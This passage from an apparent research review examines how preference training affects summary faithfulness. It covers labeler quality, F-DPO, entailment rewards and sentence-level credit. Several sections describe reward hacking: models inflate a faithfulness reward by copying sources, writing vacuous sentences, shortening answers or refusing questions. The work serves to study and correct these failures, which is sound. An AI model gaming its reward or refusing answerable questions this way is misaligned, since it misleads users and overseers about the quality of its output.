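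Because the scores are averaged, a hallucinated summary can still be chosen. The smooth landlord summary scores only 50 percent for faithfulness but averages 83 percent across FineSurE's three scores. The plain summary averages 100, but the 17-point gap is too small for the two to form a pair. A vague but faithful summary might read, "My landlord told me something on Monday. My lease runs until August." It conveys one of the four key facts, in one of its two sentences, so it scores 100 for faithfulness, 25 for completeness and 50 for conciseness, an average of 58. The rule would pair it with the smooth summary and choose the smooth one, despite its invented repairs.

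Scoring by key facts can also give a summary credit for an invented detail that happens to match one. One of the five key facts for the radio report is that officials called the president's visit private. The printed transcript does not say this, so a faithful summary cannot earn that point.

### What happened to faithfulness

The table gives the faithfulness score of Llama 3 8B before and after training, as judged by people and by two language models.

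| Training feedback | People | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Small-model score | 0.868 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Large-model score | 0.947 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| Separate scores | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| Sentence checks | 0.980 | 0.931 | 0.901 |

Sentence checks cut the share of unsupported sentences from 9.8 to 2.0 percent in the human ratings, while the small labeler's scores raised it to 13.2 percent.

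The human ratings cover 420 summaries, 70 from each of six models (the five in the table and an untrained Llama 3 70B). If the summaries averaged four sentences, the difference between 0.947 and 0.925 would be about six sentences, too few to show that one overall score works better than separate scores. Separate scores did better with both automated evaluators, though with GPT-4o the difference was almost zero. So it is unclear whether asking about faithfulness separately helps when the labeler still gives only a score from 1 to 5.

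The harm from the small labeler is better supported. The human sample is too small to rule out chance, but faithfulness also fell on a larger test set of 1,400 documents, according to both language models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2B, a smaller model, the small labeler's scores again lowered faithfulness, from 0.558 to 0.507, while sentence checks raised it to 0.613.

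Llama 3 70B's scores are weak evidence for the sentence checks, because it evaluated the trained model with the same FineSurE method that had produced the training labels. The model could have learned to avoid only the errors that the labeler detects. The gain from sentence checks shrank from 6.7 to 3.7 points when GPT-4o did the evaluation, and even this test is not fully independent, because GPT-4o used the same method. The human ratings, which show a gain of 7.8 points, are the best evidence that the improvement is real.

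The evaluators also gave different results on how far a small model can catch up with a large one. People scored the 8B model trained on sentence checks higher than the 70B model without that training (0.980 vs. 0.953). Llama 3 70B scored the two equally, and GPT-4o scored the 70B model higher (0.925 vs. 0.901).

### Did the pairs teach accuracy or origin?

To explain why sentence checks do better, the researchers first look at which models wrote the chosen and rejected summaries. Three of the 13 summarizers, or 23 percent, are older systems.

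| Feedback | Older systems' share of chosen summaries | Older systems' share of rejected summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model score | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| Large-model score | 6.2% | 74.4% |
| Separate scores | 5.1% | 81.2% |
| Sentence checks | 19.3% | 30.9% |

With separate scores, about four in five rejected summaries came from older systems such as BART, while the chosen ones almost always came from large language models. A policy can satisfy most of these pairs by writing like a large language model. Llama 3 8B already does that, so it can learn little about accuracy from them. With sentence checks, the chosen and rejected summaries often came from different large language models, so the policy has to learn a finer distinction.

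This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The small labeler's pairs were less lopsided than those from the large model's overall or separate scores, yet only the small labeler lowered faithfulness. This seems to have happened because it gave most summaries a 3 or a 4 regardless of quality, so poor summaries were often the chosen ones. Sentence checks also matched human ratings better and used key facts from human summaries, so the origin of the summaries was not the only difference. Training with each kind of feedback on pairs of summaries from language models alone would show how much origin matters.

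In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) inserted errors into good summaries to create the rejected ones, so they knew which summary was better without asking a labeler. They warn that if the two summaries also differ in style, the model may learn the style instead of faithfulness. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.73 for faithfulness after supervised training. DPO raised the score to 0.77 when the rejected summaries contained false names or other details plus unsupported information in about one sentence, but lowered it to 0.71 when the unsupported information spread over at least half of the text.

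These differences are small, and DPO's advantage disappeared in larger models. Supervised training and DPO both reached 0.93 at 3 billion parameters and 0.96 at 7 billion. Models that score this high have little room to improve on this test.

### Rewarding one quality at a time

Song and colleagues also built pairs using only one of the three percentages. The scores below come from Llama 3 70B, so they have the same weakness as the automated results above.

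| Quality rewarded | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness only | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness only | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Rewarding only completeness lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points. This modest decline is consistent with the concern that rewarding a summarizer for detail leads it to invent details. Rewarding only conciseness hardly affected faithfulness but lowered completeness by 9 points.

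Rewarding only faithfulness gave the highest faithfulness score, but it was just 1.1 points higher than when rewarding the average of all three scores, and completeness stayed slightly below its starting level. Conciseness rose by almost 24 points even though it was not rewarded, possibly because unsupported material often appears in sentences that convey no key fact, such as the closing comments that Ramnath and colleagues found in summaries of conversations. A model that learns to drop those sentences becomes both more faithful and more concise.

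The summarizer's gain in faithfulness did not come from copying more of the source. The share of words and short phrases in its summaries that do not appear in the source was 0.696 before training and 0.691 after DPO on the averaged sentence checks.

Supervised training, in which the model imitates a single summary of each document, did lead to more copying. When the model imitated the summary with the highest average score, its share of new wording fell to 0.588 and its faithfulness rose only to 0.894. When it imitated human-written summaries, faithfulness fell to 0.774. Those summaries probably include facts missing from the documents, as the introductory sentences of BBC articles do.

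Conciseness seems to be the most lasting change. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) compared SummLlama, the released model trained on sentence checks, with ordinary Llama on FeedSum documents. In a setting that balanced conciseness and completeness, SummLlama scored 0.97 for conciseness and Llama scored 0.69, but their completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.70.

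### More labels, or human ones?

Faithfulness improved quickly with the first sentence-check pairs, reaching 0.914 with 13,000 pairs and 0.937 with 23,000, then stayed at about 0.93 up to the full 92,000. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from improving the labeler than from collecting more labels.

Song and colleagues also trained the model on about 1,000 pairs from an existing set of detailed human ratings, which raised faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.874. Training on 5,000 AI-labeled pairs from FeedSum instead raised it to 0.913. Because the sets differ in size, this isn't a fair comparison of human and AI judgment, but the difference in size reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Those behind the smaller set cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries.

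Another 5,000 pairs, in which a language model had edited clinical summaries to make them better or worse, lowered faithfulness to 0.789. These pairs cover only clinical text, while the test covers seven kinds of document, so the drop may be due more to the narrow subject than to the artificial errors.

### The same labels with another training method

The researchers also tried the sentence-check labels with two methods other than DPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps, here using a reward model trained on the 92,000 pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual summaries marked desirable or undesirable instead of from comparisons.

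| Method | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Average of three qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.864 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| PPO | 0.842 | 0.426 | 0.619 |
| KTO | 0.809 | 0.788 | 0.730 |

The most faithful labels in the study therefore produced a less faithful summarizer under both alternatives. PPO made all three qualities worse, which suggests a general failure rather than a trade-off. Song and colleagues blame the reward model, which they built from Llama 3 8B. Its scores correlated at only 0.78 with the evaluations of Llama 3 70B, the labeler, so some of the labeler's judgment was lost before policy training began. Choi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human preferences, where reinforcement learning lowered an automatic faithfulness score much more than DPO did.

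KTO's average is almost as high as DPO's, but a large gain in conciseness offsets a loss of 5.5 points in faithfulness. KTO's model wrote more than twice as many unsupported sentences as DPO's (19.1 percent against 6.9), which a developer who tracked only the average would have missed. The researchers suggest that a method without direct comparisons tends to improve whichever quality is weakest, which was conciseness here.

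PPO might have done better with a larger reward model, and KTO's outcome might have changed with other settings, so these results do not show that either method always increases hallucination.

### Newer summarizers with weak and strong judges

A weak labeler can do far more damage than FeedSum's small labeler did. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on Reddit posts, using each untrained model to judge its own summaries. They tested the trained models on news articles and averaged scores for fluency, consistency with the source, relevance and coherence.

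| Model | Before RLAIF | After RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 83.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B | 78.3 | 40.8 |
| Olmo3 7B | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Apriel 15B | 95.6 | 81.8 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the collapse of OpenThinker and Qwen to poor feedback. These two models often gave unreadable scores or failed to prefer a human-written summary to their own. Unreadable scores are clearly a problem, but failing to prefer the human summary may not be, because people in Stiennon and colleagues' study often preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. The combined score also doesn't show how much of the decline was hallucination.

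Training a model on feedback from itself or a model of the same size does not always harm it. Lee and colleagues' small labeler was the same size as the policy, and training on its labels still improved the summaries people saw. In the FeedSum study, training Llama 3 70B on its own sentence checks raised its faithfulness score from 0.931 to 0.950 by its own evaluation, and from 0.925 to 0.934 by GPT-4o's.

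A much stronger judge helped in a Microsoft study of speech summarization. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarize recordings without transcribing them first. GPT-4o, which read the transcript, guided the model's choice of each word. This raised overall scores on two sets of English meetings but also made hallucinations more frequent. For example, when asked to list the television shows named in a conversation, the model repeated "How to Get Away" over and over.

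The researchers then sampled two summaries of each recording from this model, asked GPT-4.1 which was better, and used DPO to train the model on GPT-4.1's choices. Because both summaries came from the same model, training on these pairs could not make it favor one model's style over another's. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score rose from 6.05 to 6.36 on the company's own meetings, from 5.75 to 6.26 on public meetings, and from 4.93 to 5.74 on recordings in other languages.

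Ling and colleagues say that this step effectively reduced hallucinations, but the scores cannot confirm it because they combine hallucination with detail, coherence, style and adherence to instructions, and because GPT-4.1 both labeled the pairs and did the scoring. The example in the paper is also mainly a repetition error, which is much easier for a judge to notice than a plausible false detail.

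### When the preferred answer is the hallucinated one

None of these studies counts how many training pairs reward hallucinated text over faithful text. Chaduvula and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of such pairs, but they used general prompts instead of summaries. Their preference pairs come from a public collection labeled by people and models, with some artificially corrupted answers added. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or hallucinated.

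The paper that introduced F-DPO, a variant of DPO, trained seven models with both F-DPO and standard DPO. The table shows the hallucination rate, which here is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
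| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. F-DPO's rate was lower than standard DPO's in all seven models, and lower than the untrained model's in all but Gemma 2 2B.

F-DPO makes two changes, which one of the paper's examples illustrates. Asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator might prefer the confident answer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the correct but bare "Canberra". F-DPO first swaps the labels, so that Canberra becomes the chosen answer. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

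$$-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 when the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 when both are factual or both are hallucinated. $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin and is 100 in the main results. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward for Canberra must exceed the one for Sydney by 10 before the loss falls to the level standard DPO gives a tie. The first update on this pair is about twice as strong as in standard DPO. Once the gap reaches 5, standard DPO's updates are close to zero, while F-DPO's are still at nearly full strength.

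The researchers also tested each change alone on five of the models. With only the swap, the hallucination rate after DPO was lower than the untrained model's in four cases and within 0.2 points of it in the fifth, Llama 3 8B. This is good evidence that pairs with the wrong winner caused much of the increase. The margin alone reduced hallucination more than the swap did in four of the five models.

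The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The judge's scores agree well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also reflect more than factual error. In one example, a model trained with standard DPO complied with a request for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The judge gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of the measured drop in hallucination could therefore come from more frequent refusals.

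F-DPO's advantage was also much smaller on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts. As rated by GPT-4o-mini, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate relative to the untrained model in four of the seven models and raised it in three. Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the original test, rose from 1.7 to 3.0 percent. Standard DPO still raised the rate in six of the seven models, though usually by less than 2 percentage points.

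TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, includes multiple-choice questions with known answers, so scores on them do not depend on the judge. Qwen2.5 14B answered 50.0 percent of them correctly before training, 47.2 percent after standard DPO and 58.5 percent after F-DPO.

Gains from similar methods have been hard to reproduce. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one model with five other factuality methods. None clearly beat the original model on their shared tests, apart from one small gain and one misleading result from a method that gave very short answers. They ran each method once, with less training than in the original studies, so they may have missed some improvements. The choice of evidence changed the scores more than the choice of method. When they checked claims in generated biographies against the subject's Wikipedia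 article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims in the longer answers fell by about 20 percentage points.

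## Does rewarding faithfulness directly solve the problem?

A developer can reward faithfulness alone, rather than a labeler's overall preference, by using an entailment score or preference pairs that favor the more faithful summary. Both approaches have made summaries more faithful. But a faithfulness score gives no credit for useful content, so a model can also raise it by dropping details, copying the source or writing sentences too vague to be wrong.

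### An entailment score as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned to summarize BBC articles by imitating their introductory sentences. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$(1-\alpha)\log P_{\mathrm{NLI}}(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;+\;\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

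where $P_{\mathrm{NLI}}$ is the probability, according to an NLI model, that article $x$ entails summary $y$. The other term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers tried a weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$), which correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.11 and 0.25 in the standard objective.

Suppose the NLI model gives the plain landlord summary a 0.90 probability of entailment and the smooth one 0.10. The logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, so the plain summary gets a much higher reward. But the summary "My landlord told me something on Monday" might get a probability of 0.98. Its logarithm is −0.02, the highest reward of the three.

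The table compares the trained models with two supervised ones, the second of which learned only from introductions that the NLI model classified as faithful. For 100 articles, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each summary. Salience means the summary contains the important information. All figures except length are percentages.

| Model | Entailed (NLI model) | Faithful (people) | Salient (people) | Concise (people) | Length in tokens |
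|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that people judged faithful doubled. A question-answering metric not used in training rose from 41.1 to 54.8. The weak-penalty model also sampled words more randomly, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between the last two rows.

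The NLI model passed 94.7 percent of the weak-penalty summaries, while human raters passed 56.6 percent. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had called unfaithful. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article did not mention. The NLI model had passed most of these 28, and a reward based on it could not teach the policy to avoid the errors it missed.

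Summaries also became shorter as the penalty weakened, because the policy learned to include fewer details. The researchers collected 60 cases in which the NLI model's classification of a summary flipped during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

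Human raters did not seem to miss these details, since they rated the shortest summaries highest for salience. A one-sentence summary has little room, so an invented detail can take the place of an important fact. The loss of detail was much worse in the smallest model tested, with 220 million parameters, which learned to write summaries half as long as the BBC introductions.

Roit and colleagues compared their summaries of Reddit posts with those Stiennon and colleagues had released from a policy trained on human feedback. The NLI model classified 99.4 percent of the summaries from the entailment-trained policy as entailed by the post, compared with 94.6 percent of those from the human-feedback policy, hardly more than the 94.1 percent for a supervised model. The human-feedback summaries were also about 40 percent longer than the entailment-trained ones. This comparison favors the entailment-trained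 policy because the same NLI model supplied its reward, but the question-answering metric ranked the two policies in the same order.

### More faithful, or just more copied?

Sentences copied from the source are rarely unfaithful, and *FEQA* found in 2020 that factual errors became more frequent as models moved further from the source's wording. A new training method can therefore appear to make a model's own writing more faithful when it has only taught the model to copy more.

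Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a control for copying. They plotted how faithful baseline summaries are at different levels of copying, then compared each new method with the baseline at the same level. Suppose a baseline copies 60 percent of its words and 80 percent of its summaries are faithful, while a new method copies 75 percent and reaches 88 percent. If the baseline also reaches 88 percent when it copies 75 percent, the new method has improved faithfulness no more than extra copying would.

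By this standard, the methods Ladhak and colleagues tested did not consistently improve on the control. But they also trained a selector to choose the most faithful and least copied of several candidate summaries. In human evaluations on two datasets, its choices were more faithful than the baseline's summaries and copied less.

Copying probably explains little of the gain from the entailment reward. With the weak penalty, the share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69 to 75 percent, as we would expect if the model stopped inventing names and places. A measure close to the average length of a copied stretch rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens, so the model was not copying whole phrases. But Roit and colleagues did not compare their models with a control at the same level of copying.

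### How a faithfulness reward can teach copying

A recent experiment shows how extensively models can copy their sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages, rather than summaries, but rewarded them with the faithfulness score used for summaries. This score is the share of sentences that the source supports, measured here by a version of MiniCheck.

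The researchers call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise. Let $\rho$ be the copied share of an answer's sentences, and suppose the checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. Copied sentences then contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward, and authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$. Adding the two and grouping the terms that contain $\rho$ gives

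$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

The reward equals the support rate of the sentences the model writes itself, plus the share of sentences it copies times the difference between the copied sentences' support rate and that of its own. If the checker marks 80 percent of the model's own sentences and 95 percent of copied ones as supported, an answer that copies 40 percent of its sentences earns $0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.86$. Copying 70 percent raises the reward to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

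The advantage of copied sentences is real: in one collection of model responses, human annotators found errors in 12.2 percent of authored sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones. The checker also accepted authored sentences more often when their wording was closer to the passages, so a model could benefit from paraphrasing closely.

Pham and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, uses the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt instead. Each response gets an advantage

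$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Copied" is the percentage of words in copied runs. "Empty" is the percentage of supported authored sentences that the question alone also supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the text.

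| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Empty | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
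| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

GRPO raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9. The copied share rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent, and answers shrank from 74 to 14 words. By the end, 81 percent of the answers contained no authored sentences. *Multi-Reward Hacking* repeats a formal definition under which a measured reward is hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another while doing worse on the true goal. If finding the expected answers stands in for the true goal, GRPO's result fits that definition.

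Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut from the same training. It copied under 5 percent of its words and wrote sentences such as "A film was made." Its answers averaged about eight words and contained only 0.5 percent of the expected short answers, but its reward was 99.8.

### Why the penalties moved the problem

The usual drift penalty kept Qwen's copying near its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were empty. The penalty applies equally to better writing and to shortcuts. At the optimum, with the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.04, the 0.045 lead in the copying example triples the odds of the answer that copies more. The same lead from more reliable sentences would also triple the odds, and a larger $\beta$ would shrink both increases.

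The copying penalty was proportional to the share of text copied, and was set so that a copied sentence would earn no more reward than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8 percent, but the model refused to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. The reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most refusals as supported. A refusal copies little and makes no factual claim, so it avoids the penalty and usually passes the check.

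GRPO made this worse by giving every word in an answer the same advantage. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, an answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and earns a reward of 1. Another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and earns 2/3. With only these two answers in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two supported sentences in the other answer. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so a model can also increase its reward by writing less.

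### Crediting one sentence at a time

The researchers' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence no credit if it is copied, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it is 0.5 or lower. Any other sentence earns

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which is 0.26 for a probability of 0.6, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for certainty. GRPO then compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all the sentences in the group, instead of comparing whole answers. For the two answers above, if the checker is certain about every supported sentence and none is empty, the advantages become:

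| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 1, two authored and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2, two authored and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Pham and colleagues tested the method on four models and five sets of questions. In all 20 combinations, the model copied less, refused less and wrote fewer empty sentences after training. The error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38 percent, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46 percent. These figures come from automatic evaluators that were not used in training. Human annotators checked one combination and found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent.

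When the researchers rewarded each supported sentence separately, without testing for copied or empty sentences, the models copied more after training than before in every combination.

The remedy has drawbacks. The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases an AI judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. A close paraphrase also counts as authored, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations. Copying is also harmless where readers want exact quotations.

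Applying the method to summaries would require a new test for empty sentences, because the current one relies on a question and an ordinary summary has none. The post supports the empty sentence "My landlord told me something on Monday," which would also pass the copying test because it shares only four consecutive words with the post. A developer could require each sentence to convey a key fact, as FineSurE does when it measures conciseness.

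### Pairs that differ in only a few facts

With DPO, a developer can target faithfulness by choosing pairs in which the rejected summary contains an error but otherwise differs little from the preferred one. Song and colleagues chose pairs by faithfulness alone, without requiring the summaries to be otherwise similar, and their model became more faithful with almost no loss of completeness. Matching the summaries more closely should make it harder for a model to learn style or length instead of accuracy.

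Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, get similar pairs from the model itself. They pair the summary that beam search ranks as most probable with either the runner-up or the summary from greedy decoding. They then score both summaries with two metrics that take little compute, SummaC and a measure of how closely each summary sentence resembles the source. If the metrics rank the summaries' faithfulness differently, they discard the pair, which removes 27 to 37 percent of the pairs.

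BART improved much more on BBC articles when the two summaries in each training pair were nearly identical. Its AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 with such pairs, but only to 72.0 when one summary came from random sampling and the two shared little wording. Requiring the metrics to agree also helped. Llama 3.2 3B's AlignScore on BBC articles rose from 86.1 to 88.7 when both metrics were used and disagreements were dropped, but fell to 85.0 when only the resemblance measure was used.

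The researchers also trained models on Reddit posts and compared them with versions trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the new summaries in 500 comparisons.

| Model | AlignScore at the start | After human preferences | After similar pairs | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against human-preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
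| GPT-J 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 89.1 | – | 90.9 | 40.8% | – |

The summaries with the best AlignScores lost most of these comparisons, although the two results closest to 50 percent could be due to chance. According to GPT-4o-mini's explanations, the winning summaries contained more detail. The similar-pair models had learned to leave out details that might be wrong, much as the policy trained on entailment had. An AI labeler with this judge's preferences would have pushed the models back toward more detailed summaries. The averages do not show how often the losing summary was the more faithful one, though, and some of the extra detail was probably true and useful.

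AlignScore may also overstate the improvement, because it is an entailment metric like SummaC, which helped label the pairs. Ye and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

### Inserted errors and detected errors

In TrueBrief, the rejected summary is a good one with errors inserted. Lakara and colleagues also tried running DPO with three damaged versions of each summary instead of one, but this did not help. The smallest model's faithfulness score was 0.77 with one rejected summary and 0.73 or 0.74 with three, depending on the loss.

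The researchers noticed that very short summaries tend to score well on faithfulness, so they also had GPT-4o rate completeness from 1 to 5. Summaries from the smallest model rated slightly higher after DPO than after supervised training (2.66 against 2.54), while those from the 3-billion-parameter model rated slightly lower (3.43 against 3.52). Both differences are smaller than the variation between measurements, so there is no sign that the modest gain in faithfulness came from dropping content.

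Inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore had GPT-4o mark unsupported words in about 112,000 summaries by four models. They trained each model to imitate the faithful summaries and to avoid the marked words. Their most stable method adds this loss for each marked word:

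$$-\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the word. The loss approaches zero as the word becomes unlikely, so training stops pushing. Another method, gradient ascent, minimizes $\log p$, which keeps falling without limit. This may be why gradient ascent helped only when the researchers gave it a very small weight, and destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text at larger ones.

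The gains over imitating faithful summaries alone were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B on everyday dialogues, the $-\log(1-p)$ loss raised the consistency rating from GPT-4o from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5 and AlignScore from 0.900 to 0.918. GPT-4o had also marked the errors in the training data, so its rating is not independent.

Training for faithfulness may also remove relevant details from a summary, as one of the paper's examples shows. Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons because she has to shop, cook and clean. In the ordinary model's summary, Robert will provide the store's address, but in the dialogue he asks Pam for it. Training with the $-\log(1-p)$ loss corrects this error, but the new summary no longer explains why Pam needs help. A faithfulness score would reflect the correction but not the omission.

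The studies differ in whether they looked for such losses:

| Study | Source of the errors | Check on coverage | Check on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakara and colleagues | Inserted into good summaries | Completeness ratings by GPT-4o | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Marked by GPT-4o in model summaries | None | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Natural differences between similar summaries | Overall preferences of GPT-4o-mini | None |

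None of the three measured copying, so we cannot tell how much of each gain would remain under the comparison that Ladhak and colleagues proposed. Training on pairs with nearly the same wording does little to reward copying, but the policy may still copy more. In the experiment on retrieved passages, DPO raised the copied share from 38.8 to 44.9 percent even though the two answers in every pair copied almost equally.

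Some developers also control length or coverage when they choose pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which is not about summaries, keeps only pairs whose lengths differ by at most 10 percent, because more factual responses tend to be shorter and DPO would otherwise teach the model to write much shorter answers. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) controls coverage in pairs of patient-record summaries. It compares its trained model with a method in which the original model writes eight summaries and a verifier selects one. That method requires no training, but it involves generating and checking eight summaries for every one it delivers.

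## Does preference training make models change what a source says?

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed four Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 language models through training. After preference training, all four misreported more of the documents whose claims conflict with what models have learned. Some summaries stated the opposite of the source with no sign of a change, which makes them intrinsic hallucinations. An AI labeled nearly all of Tulu 3's preference pairs, but the study has no version trained on human labels, so it cannot show that AI labels were the cause.

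### The same document with a different claim

The researchers built 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models believe in one document and conflicts with it in the other. In one pair, the first document reports that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the second reports that they sleep most safely on their stomachs. The documents average 264 words and present every claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so the style doesn't indicate whether a claim is false.

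Of the 940 pairs, 386 are about safety topics (health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes), 248 are about plain facts or mathematics, and 306 are about contested questions, such as immigration policy, on which a model should have no firm belief.

Each model summarized every document in one sentence. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, then judged whether the summary reported the claim at full strength. A summary that reports the claim and adds a separate note disputing it also counts as faithful. The main measure is

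$$\text{gap} = P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{agreeing source}) - P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{conflicting source})$$

A model that summarizes badly would do badly on both versions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. After DPO, Tulu 3 8B was faithful to 96.2 percent of the agreeing sources and 70.1 percent of the conflicting ones, a gap of 26.1 percentage points.

### The gap after each stage of training

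The Allen Institute for AI develops both model families and releases copies saved after each stage of training. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After supervised training | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
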